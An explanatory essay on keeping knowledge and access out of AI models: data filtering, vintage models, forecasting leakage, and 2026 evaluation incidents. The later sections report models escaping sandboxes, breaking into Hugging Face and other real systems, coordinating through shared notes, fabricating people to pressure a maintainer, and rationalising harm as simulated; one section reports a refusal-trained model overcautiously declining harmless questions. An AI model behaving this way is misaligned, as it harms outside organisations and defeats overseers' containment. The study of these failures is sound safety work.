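The largest models trained this way scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their performance dropped slightly in biology and not noticeably elsewhere. Their free-form answers were often nonsense. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model gave contaminated food as the cause, while a model trained with a milder form of token filtering gave bullying, peer pressure and social media.

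The researchers measure the effect as a *compute slowdown*. Let C_f be the compute used to train a model on filtered data, and C_u the compute with which an unfiltered model would learn to predict medical text equally well. The slowdown is

C_f / C_u.

For the largest models it was about 30 when they filtered whole documents and more than 7,000 when they filtered tokens.

These ratios can be converted to model sizes because Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. A slowdown of 30 means that the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in their series, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extending the unfiltered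 trend beyond what they measured.

A slowdown of 7,000 describes how little medicine the model learned during training, not how much work it takes to restore the knowledge. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on medical text, the token-filtered model needed only about nine times as much text as the document-filtered one to catch up with the unfiltered model, although their slowdowns differed by a factor of more than 200.

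### Training against a subject

Filtering does nothing to stop a model from learning the missing subject later. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make that later learning harder too. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20 per cent of the tokens, and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step using the most medical of the removed documents, adjusting the weights to increase the model's prediction penalty instead of reducing it.

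They then counted how many tokens of medical text it took for each model to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. These are the results for models with about a billion parameters:

| Method | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents and suppressing medicine during training | 2.09 million |

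Suppression raised the amount of fine-tuning needed more than twentyfold over filtering alone. In the smallest models, with 113 million parameters, the increase was only threefold. Suppression made the models barely worse at general prediction and somewhat worse at biology.

All of these amounts are small in absolute terms. 100,000 tokens is about the length of one short book, and 2.09 million is perhaps fifteen long ones. Every model eventually caught up. The figures can't be compared directly with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the models, the subject and the measure of performance all differ. Predicting medical text as well as a small unfiltered model is probably much easier than answering specialist questions.

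Suppression also weakens the access-based claim in one respect. After ordinary filtering, a developer can say that the model was never trained on the removed documents. Glarou and Jaggi used some of those documents to adjust the weights, so the developer of a suppressed model would have to rely on that training having worked.

### Would it work on a large model?

Today's leading models are far larger than the ones in these studies and learn from far more text. Filtering and suppression both had more effect on the larger models studied, which is encouraging. But Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse if a sufficiently capable model can learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses.

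Results for stand-in subjects such as medicine may also not carry over to dangerous knowledge. Medicine has its own exams and a distinctive vocabulary, which help researchers separate it from other subjects, but dangerous abilities may depend partly on text that doesn't look dangerous. A classifier that finds text about a subject may therefore miss the text that most improves a model's ability. WMDP-Bio tests only factual recall. Making a weapon also takes practical laboratory skills, and a low score doesn't show how much a model could help with those.

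### A genome model without viruses

Biologists have tried filtering the training data of a full-scale model to guard against a real danger. The model, Evo 2, predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence much as a language model predicts the next token. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* says that Evo 2 learned from over 9.3 trillion letters, including more than 128,000 whole genomes. The developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi but not bacteria.

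The exclusion seemed to work well at first. Evo 2 did no better than chance on some tasks involving the excluded viruses, according to ScienceBlog. Its developers also tried to get it to produce harmful viral proteins, and described the results as "effectively random".

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, later tested how well the exclusion held up. In some cases further training quickly restored the missing knowledge, though what the model learned carried over much less well between distantly related viruses. They also found that, before further training, the released model held some information about the excluded viruses' properties. The developers' tests were accurate about what Evo 2 produced, but they had not shown that all the relevant knowledge was missing.

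No version of Evo 2 was trained with the viruses included, so it is hard to say how much difference the exclusion made. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training matching pairs of protein models, with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only about 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. For other proteins, they improved 99 per cent as much, so the filter was fairly selective.

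Its effect was very uneven across virus families, however, with most of the lost performance coming from a single family and almost none from some others. Even for the largest model, restoring that performance took only about $80 of computing. The scarcity of suitable text, in which O'Brien and colleagues placed some hope, offers less protection here because biologists routinely share viral sequences for research.

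### With the answer on the page

The main limit on filtering is that a model can still use the missing knowledge if someone supplies it in context. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Both filtered and unfiltered models answered well when given the relevant summary. The filtered models had still learned to read from the rest of their training text, so they could get the biology they needed from the summary.

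The researchers chose questions that a layperson could easily answer using the summary. The result therefore shows that a filtered model can find an answer in a summary it is given, but not how well it could work from a collection of textbooks. Rathi and Radford suggest that a capable model would have to reason in writing at some length about an unfamiliar subject, which would give monitoring software more chances to notice what it was doing.

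O'Brien and colleagues also point out that anyone who can find the right passage could read it without the model, so the model may add little. This is convincing if the passage is a clear summary, but less so if it is a difficult paper that the person can't follow, or if someone later connects the model to a search tool.

Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models helped by making them worse at using biology passages in their input. But none of the defences the researchers tested, alone or combined, held up when a model received both further training and the relevant passage.

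### Facts that vaccine researchers need too

Supplying knowledge in context can also be useful, because much dangerous biology has good uses, such as making vaccines. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its model's weights private could train the model on filtered data and give only vetted researchers a database of sensitive papers. The company would have to decide early, because Rathi and Radford found that starting to filter 40 per cent of the way through training made filtering about ten times less effective.

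Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue against filtering in *Mark, Don't Erase*. They say that it permanently destroys useful material, and that a model refuses more precisely when it has learned the dangerous material. In their method, a token marks dangerous sentences during training. The model learns to give dangerous answers when the token is present and to refuse when it is absent, and the provider never gives the token to the public.

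In a model with 14 billion parameters, this reduced accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 79.2 to 17.9 per cent, while accuracy on general and harmless biology questions fell only from 79.7 to 74.2. Ordinary refusal training cut the WMDP-Bio score further, to 1.9 per cent, but accuracy on the general and harmless biology questions dropped to 47.9. That model had become far too cautious, and refused 97 of 166 harmless virology questions, compared with 33 for the model trained with the special token. Lee and colleagues compared their method with refusal training and unlearning, but not with training on filtered data.

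Rathi and Radford's result seems to point the other way. After identical refusal training, their token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it rarely refused other questions.

The two results may be compatible, because the tasks differ. A model can separate medicine from everything else without medical knowledge, by detecting unfamiliar words. The finer distinction between dangerous and harmless virology probably requires some knowledge of both. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models were indeed poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, both of which the filter had removed.

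A model trained with Lee and colleagues' method still contains the dangerous answers, so its safety depends on its learned tendency to refuse. Lee and colleagues assume the provider keeps the weights private, and make no claim about what would happen if someone else obtained them.

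## How does excluded knowledge get back into a model?

Checking whether a filter has removed dangerous biology takes specialist questions and people who can judge the answers. A *vintage* language model, which learns only from text written before a certain date, is much easier to check because anyone can ask it about later events.

In April, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented talkie, the largest vintage model they knew of, in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. They call vintage models "contamination-free by construction", meaning that the training text can't contain the answers to a modern test. But when someone asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed three of his laws, two of them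 with the wrong year. It had also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

The developers report all this themselves and blame imperfect filtering. Their design would rule out later knowledge if every page in the collection were dated correctly.

Talkie's answers are a poor guide to what it learned in training. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it answered that a second world war was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". It may have learned only patchy information about the Second World War, or a question about the future may prompt an answer in the style of the 1920s. Either way, someone who asked only that question would have wrongly concluded that its training data contained nothing about that war.

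### Old books with new pages

Some later text gets in because library catalogues give the wrong date, and some was added to books that really are old. The Decoder explains that a 1960 edition of a 1925 book may have a new preface, and that editors add footnotes long after the author has died. Levine and colleagues built a classifier to detect anachronistic phrases, but it missed some.

Transcription is another source of modern facts. Nothing published in 1930 was digital, so software has to transcribe scans of the pages. In the team's experiments, conventional software made so many mistakes that models learned only 30 per cent as efficiently from its output as from human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. Newer transcription software, built on models that process both images and text, is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts that aren't on the page. The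 team is developing its own software to avoid both problems.

Modern knowledge can also enter after the main training. To turn talkie into a conversation partner, the developers first fine-tuned it on material from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar works. Then Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its answers, and further training pushed talkie towards the ones with better grades. Finally, they fine-tuned it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Grading by a modern model can influence the model being trained even when it supplies no facts. After the grading stage, an earlier, smaller version of talkie wrote in listicles, the numbered lists common on websites.

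### A stricter attempt

Luo and colleagues tried to close these routes in TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. They removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, donors' notes, web addresses and publishers' details from the text. Such details can resurface in a model's output, as when an earlier model of London writing from 1800 to 1875 produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Luo and colleagues also built the model's token vocabulary from the old text alone.

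They also imposed a rule on the answers they used for later training. Each answer had to come from a historical passage *p*. If V(*p*) is the set of words in that passage and A is a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this", then every word of the answer had to belong to

V(*p*) ∪ A.

Any number in the answer had to appear in the passage. A program discarded answers that broke this rule, with small allowances for word endings and scanning errors.

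The rule keeps out modern words but still lets in some modern influence. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, which people then reviewed, and language models helped choose which examples to keep. A fine-tuned copy of TypewriterLM wrote the questions for the much larger second set.

To measure what still leaked, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. They dropped events whose description revealed a year and those that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite couldn't answer correctly, which left 1,744. They gave each model the description of an event and asked what it was and when it happened. They counted an answer as recall if it added something correct to the description.

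| Model | Cutoff | Recalled from before the cutoff | Recalled from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

These are the versions trained for conversation, and the TypewriterLM version is the one trained on the larger set of examples. When a correct answer also had to include the right year, TypewriterLM answered correctly for 0.1 per cent of later events and the others for none.

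TimeCapsuleLLM's perfect score means very little, because it could hardly recall anything from its own period either. Talkie's 0.9 per cent is about nine events, and TypewriterLM's 0.6 per cent is about seven. TypewriterLM leaked more relative to what it could recall at all, at about 3 per cent of its recall rate for earlier events, compared with just under 2 per cent for talkie. With so few events, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the test gives no clear sign that the stricter filters helped.

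The researchers traced some leaks to probable sources. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, which is mentioned in a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States* in its training text. The library's records date every volume of a series by the year the series began, in this case 1882. An earlier version of the model generated a description of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because volumes of the journal of the House of Representatives were likewise dated 1789. The researchers have not yet found where the model learned about the International Labour Organization, founded in 1919.

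### Forecasting the past

Researchers often test how well a model predicts events by asking it about past ones, because waiting for new outcomes can take years. They pick a question whose outcome is already known, tell the model to answer as of an earlier date, and let it search only for pages from before that date. *Temporal leakage* occurs when later information reaches the model anyway.

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether search engines' date filters keep out pages that reveal the answers to forecasting questions. They took 393 questions from a forecasting site and collected about 100 pages for each. Google's filter let through at least one page that revealed the answer for 41 per cent of the questions, and DuckDuckGo's did so for 55 per cent.

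Some of these pages had changed since publication. A database of missile tests first published in 2017 included launches up to 2023. An article from 2016 contained no later information, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but discussed Finland joining NATO in 2023. Omissions can also reveal information. A search on whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024 returned a timeline of the conflict up to 2025, and the absence of a war from it suggested the answer.

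The researchers measured the effect with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. The model they tested averaged 0.242 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with the leakiest pages. They chose the 93 questions in this comparison because each had a page that revealed the answer, so the improvement would be smaller over a typical set.

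Even if every altered page were removed, the order of the search results could still reveal later events. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Goel and colleagues searched for "October 7" among pages from before 2022 and got prominent articles about conflict in the Middle East. The date became associated with the war between Israel and Hamas only in 2023, so a present-day search engine had picked out old pages that later events made relevant.

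Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, estimated how much of a model's reasoning depends on leaks. They split its written explanation into separate claims and measured how far each claim moved the forecast, averaged over the different combinations of other claims it could join. If φᵢ is the influence of claim *i*, and ℓᵢ is 1 when the claim became public only after the cutoff and 0 otherwise, the leaked share is

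Σ|φᵢ|ℓᵢ / Σ|φᵢ|.

For three models answering from memory, the share was between 1 and 5 per cent. Date-filtered search raised it to between 5 and 13 per cent. On questions whose outcomes came after the models' training ended, and so could not be remembered, the share was 17 to 18.5 per cent with search and under 1 per cent without it. The measure covers only what a model writes down, so it would miss a model that remembers an outcome and makes up a plausible argument for it.

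Even a faint memory of an outcome can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose a model with no memory of an event that did happen would give it a probability of 40 per cent, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, the model answers 70 per cent and its score improves to 0.09. In general, moving a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth removes a share *w*(2 − *w*) of the squared error, so moving it halfway removes three quarters of the error.

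Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested this formula by training two copies of a model on news-style documents that were identical except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes. One such document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 per question improved it by 0.063. The formula predicted the gains fairly well except on the hardest questions, where it overestimated them.

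### A city identified by its distances

In all these cases, the missing fact was written down somewhere the model could read it. A model can also piece together a subject from fragments, as GPT-2 did with French. Its developers removed non-English web pages from the training text, which left only about 10 megabytes of French, according to *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019). GPT-2 could still translate, though not well.

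A harder case is a fact that appears in none of the documents but follows from many of them together. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave five large cities code names such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements giving each city's distance and direction from known cities. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added random errors of up to 200 kilometres. When they asked which city a code name stood for, the model gave the right name, such as Paris, 56 per cent of the time. It could also often pick out a dish typical of the city.

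The model answered without writing out any reasoning, and its input contained none of the distances. An ordinary GPT-3.5 given up to 200 of the training examples in its input did no better than the baseline. So the fine-tuned model seems to have worked out the cities during training, where nobody could have read its reasoning.

In another task, each training document recorded a single toss of a coin. To tell with 90 per cent reliability whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time, someone needs at least 122 tosses. The models were bad at naming the right figure, and all preferred 80 per cent. But those trained on the 80 per cent coin preferred it more strongly, and the researchers could use this difference to correctly identify which coin 22 of 24 models had been trained on.

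The method failed in other ways too. When the hidden city was Ankara, the models answered Istanbul, even when the data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. They had trouble telling Paris from a small French town. They also had help from an instruction that the code names stood for real cities, which ordinary training text wouldn't include. Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

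Later results have been mixed. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictional chatbots, then showed it sample replies and asked for the chatbot's name. It could recognise Pangolin, which always answers in German, but struggled with the other two. Seeing replies made up mostly of words beginning with vowels made it less likely to name the chatbot that talks that way. It was better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that were trained only to choose risky options and could then report that they were risky.

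Training a model to give bird names from the 19th century made it behave in general as if it came from that century, according to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026). Such a model still has whatever modern knowledge it learned earlier, so an old-fashioned manner is weak evidence that a vintage model knows nothing modern.

### What an auditor has to check

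An auditor needs access to the text from every stage of training, including any answers that other models wrote or graded, and a list of everything the model can look up while running. The date on a document is not enough, as the mineral reports showed.

If the training text is searchable, the auditor can look for the fact there. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, did this for OLMo-2, an open model with an indexed training collection. They found no text from the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee after 2 November 2022, although the model's stated cutoff was a year later. Without such an index, people often estimate whether a model has seen a document from the probability it assigns to the words. In this study, those estimates mostly reflected the document's date and type. Among documents of the same year and type, the estimates didn't distinguish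 those in OLMo-2's collection from the rest.

The auditor should then question the model, using a test that would reveal the knowledge if it were there. Luo and colleagues tested talkie on events from before its cutoff. It recalled 8.8 per cent of them before its conversational training and 53.3 per cent afterwards. Most of that knowledge was presumably in the model before this training, so a test of the earlier version would have missed it.

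A model can also do better than chance without knowing the answers. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only the date of a quarter and asked whether US economic growth had been above 2 per cent. A model whose training ended in 2011 scored 0.60 on later quarters, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. It therefore makes sense to compare modern models with one that can't know the answers. Six of the seven modern models scored clearly higher than such a model, which suggests that they remembered some of the outcomes.

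Another common check compares a model's forecasts of events before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of it on five leading models, using only questions settled after their training. Four still did significantly better on the older questions, since a model's training data is more relevant to events soon after its cutoff than to events a year later. They proved that scores alone can't separate this effect from leakage, however many questions there are.

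A sudden drop in a model's forecasting advantage exactly at the cutoff is better evidence of leakage. GPT-5.5 showed such a drop: its advantage over comparison forecasts fell by 0.078 on the Brier scale at the December 2025 cutoff. Several other models showed no significant leakage, but the tests could have missed effects smaller than roughly 0.05 to 0.1.

Searching the training text won't find a fact that the text only implies, so the auditor also has to consider what a capable reader could infer from all of it together. The answer can change with the model. In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both models, with the same training examples. Even if an auditor accepts that one model can't infer a fact, they would have to check again when the developer trains a better model on the same text.

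## How did AI models without internet access reach the internet in 2026?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both ran tests in which models were supposed to have no internet access but got online anyway. OpenAI's models had no direct connection, but they reached the internet through another program that had one. In Anthropic's tests, the connection was open all along and nobody had checked it. Both failures happened even though an engineer can list a computer's network connections and test each one, which makes them easier to check than a model's knowledge.

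Both companies were measuring how well their models could hack. Developers do this before release to decide what safeguards a model needs. They switch off the filters that normally block hacking to see everything the model can do. With the filters off, the sandbox is the main protection for people outside the test.

### A service with its own connection

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that require a model to find and exploit flaws in software. The models needed to install software packages. To avoid connecting them to the public internet, OpenAI ran an internal service called Artifactory, which fetched packages from outside for them. The models were supposed to reach only this service outside the sandbox. In its 21 July disclosure of the incident, OpenAI (2026) described the set-up as "a highly isolated environment".

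According to OpenAI's later technical report, on 9 July a model took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly, but the network controls blocked it. The model then exploited a flaw in the package service and got online through that service's connection. The sandbox had no connection of its own, as OpenAI had believed, but OpenAI had wrongly assumed that the service would only fetch packages.

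The models targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because it might have the answers to the test. They used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, along with flaws in the company's own systems, to run commands on 41 of its dataset servers between 11 and 13 July and copy four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

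One warning had come on 8 May, when a model in training that couldn't open some linked files tried and failed to get the package service to fetch them. By 26 May other models had got online this way. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. After the package service crashed on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it and blocked the flaws it had found. Within two days of the new version starting up, models used a different flaw to get back on the internet.

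Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's network led its staff to a store of stolen credentials, some of which Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

### One connection leads to another

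A system can reach the machines and services it can contact directly. If it can take over any of these, it can also reach everything they can contact, and the same applies to each further machine or service it can take over. The system is cut off from the internet only if none of these steps leads there. In OpenAI's case, the system could contact the package service directly and could reach the internet by taking over that service.

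An engineer can look up which machines connect to each other, but working out which ones an AI system could take over requires judging its ability. The claim that the system "has no route to the internet" is therefore partly a claim about its ability, and a more capable model can make it false even if the network hasn't changed.

OpenAI's arrangement would have failed Goguen and Meseguer's stricter test of noninterference from the start, because the packages came from the internet, so what the models saw depended on what outsiders had published. A developer could instead copy the necessary packages onto a server and then disconnect the server from the internet. A model that took over the server would gain access to the packages and anything else the server could still reach.

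OpenAI has since removed the package service from these sandboxes and now bars high-risk work from reaching the internet even indirectly. It still lets such work use a service that holds cached internet content when a particular task needs it. This exception is safe only if the models can't take over that service or use it to reach the internet.

The package service also let models communicate between test runs that were assumed to be separate. They left notes for each other there, at first without exploiting any flaw, because OpenAI had given them all the same login. One model's discovery could help the rest. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed in the notes were among those 198. OpenAI thinks these apparently impossible tasks were a major reason the models probed their surroundings.

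### An open connection that nobody tested

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found six test runs, out of 141,006, in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises.

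The machines these models used were connected to the internet, so the models didn't have to bypass any barrier to get online. Anyone could have discovered the problem by trying to load a web page from one of them. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found transcripts that its first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. The model tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but the command for giving up didn't work. It then broke into an outside party's machine.

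Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that is not the chance that a model with internet access will attack somebody. The 141,006 runs are all those in which Anthropic thought the model could have got online, and in many of them the model may have had no reason to look beyond its assigned target. The seven runs now known are also not independent, since in four of them the model attacked the same company.

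The number of incidents is also a minimum. The wider search found all four known cases again, which is reassuring, but a search that misses half of all such cases would still find all four one time in sixteen. Anthropic's researchers also knew by then what such cases looked like. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security executive in *TechRadar*, says that four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by AI agents in training or testing between July and October.

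Despite this uncertainty, a single run that reached the internet is enough to disprove the claim that the machines were offline. If the search had found no intrusions, the machines could still have been online, because a model may not use a connection it has.

### Internet access on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had a similar incident, but it had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools for a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, says that the models took 19 actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

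In the worst case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting harm.

Going by these figures, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, which is thousands of times the rate in Anthropic's first search. The difference is probably due more to the conditions than to the models. AISI's runs all had an open connection and a hard task, and some had faulty instructions that led the model to think there was no legitimate solution. Yet some models misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Neither rate is a good guide to how often models misbehave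 in ordinary use.

The models did not try to break out of AISI's sandbox. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models, and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It concluded that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had tightened internet access and added live monitoring.

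### When the targets looked real

Once Anthropic's models were online, little except their own dispositions protected other people's systems. All of the models had been through safety training. The three models in the July report had the same kind of open connection but behaved differently when there were signs that their targets were real.

During an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with almost the same name. It wrote in its reasoning that the website was real, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It then downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

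Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package in a public software registry. It wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that they were staged. The registry removed the package within an hour, but it had already run on 15 outside machines. The model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

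The third, an unreleased research model, broke into an unrelated company's system, eventually recognised that the company was real, and stopped.

The date was correct. Mythos 5 had presumably learned from text that ended before 2026 and assumed that the present was when that text ended. In later tests, Anthropic recorded a similar argument that the year "in reality" was 2025. A model disposed to avoid harming real people can still harm people it believes are part of a game. It also needs accurate information about where it is, so a claim about its disposition may depend on a claim about what it knows.

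Anthropic's instructions made the error more likely by stating as fact that there was no internet access. The mistake that left the connection open also gave the model a reason to think that using it was harmless, so the second safeguard depended on the first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still makes sense if someone has misconfigured the machine.

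Bad information explains only part of the model's behaviour. When Anthropic showed the outputs from the incident one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79 per cent to be from real systems. During the incident itself, the model clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning for about 1 per cent of its actions. In replays, stronger evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to say so but hardly changed what it did. An unambiguous statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

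In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training. By September, it attributed them partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring now. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model recognised the real company, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays. If it had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 57 per cent chance of still going after a hundred. If it instead kept repeating the same bad reasoning, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

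To compare more models, Anthropic built simulated versions of these situations. In one, a model could finish a capture-the-flag exercise only by going outside the stated scope. In the other, it could complete an ordinary computing task only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action (capture the flag) | Runs with an attempted escape (sandbox) |
|---|---|---|
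| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the capture-the-flag runs. Opus 4.7, the model that attacked a real company in four separate runs, had one of the lower rates of severe harm in that exercise. Good behaviour in one situation evidently does little to predict good behaviour in another. The absolute rates are also uncertain, because an AI auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and any model that said it was in a simulation was correct.

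The models' dispositions provided some protection in these cases, and clear instructions strengthened it. In replays, Opus 4.7 acted against the real company 69 per cent of the time, but never when a note from the operator prohibited access. OpenAI found that using the instructions and surrounding software from its public products could make its models over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. That large reduction does not rule out attacks, and developers run these tests many thousands of times.

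### How much margin does a software barrier have?

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a test of the barriers themselves. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the part of the network used for research. AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

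GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A successful run cost a median of $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Models had improved quickly. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May the best model solved AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network in only 6 of 10 attempts.

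The December test was easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that no human defenders were watching, and that AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it didn't work well in the simulation. Even though this was a test of network security, someone had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal services that they should have had to hack their way to. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or evade a capable security team.

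This case does show how quickly a software barrier can become inadequate as models grow more skilled. Anyone who had tested this network only against GPT-5.6 Sol would have recorded no break-ins, and the Astra models would then have broken in every time. The network's flaws were there from the start, and its security depended on how hard they were to find. Greater skill gives a model no such advantage against a random key, unless the model can break into wherever the key is stored.

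Some barriers still hold. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on real software and hardware in which GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 per cent. Neither solved any in the top category, "Elite". But SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's own tests Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox and, separately, took full control of a hardened operating system. Many sandboxes rely on these kinds of barrier.

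OpenAI's answer is to use several independent layers of defence, so that one flaw is not enough to let a model through. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of getting through each of three layers, and the chances are independent, it gets through all three one time in a thousand. A better model with a 50 per cent chance against each layer gets through all three one time in eight. That is 125 times as often, although its chance against each layer is only five times as high. Three layers are still much better than one, but the added protection shrinks quickly as models become more skilled, and it is smaller from the start if the layers share a flaw.

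Removing connections is a more durable safeguard, because a model can't take over a service that isn't there. To reach the internet, a model on a machine with no network connection would have to rely on the people who handle the machine or on physical channels its designers never intended.

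## Which channels do designers overlook?

In the early 1970s, many organisations ran other people's programs on large shared computers. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to stop such a program from passing a customer's private data to the program's owner.

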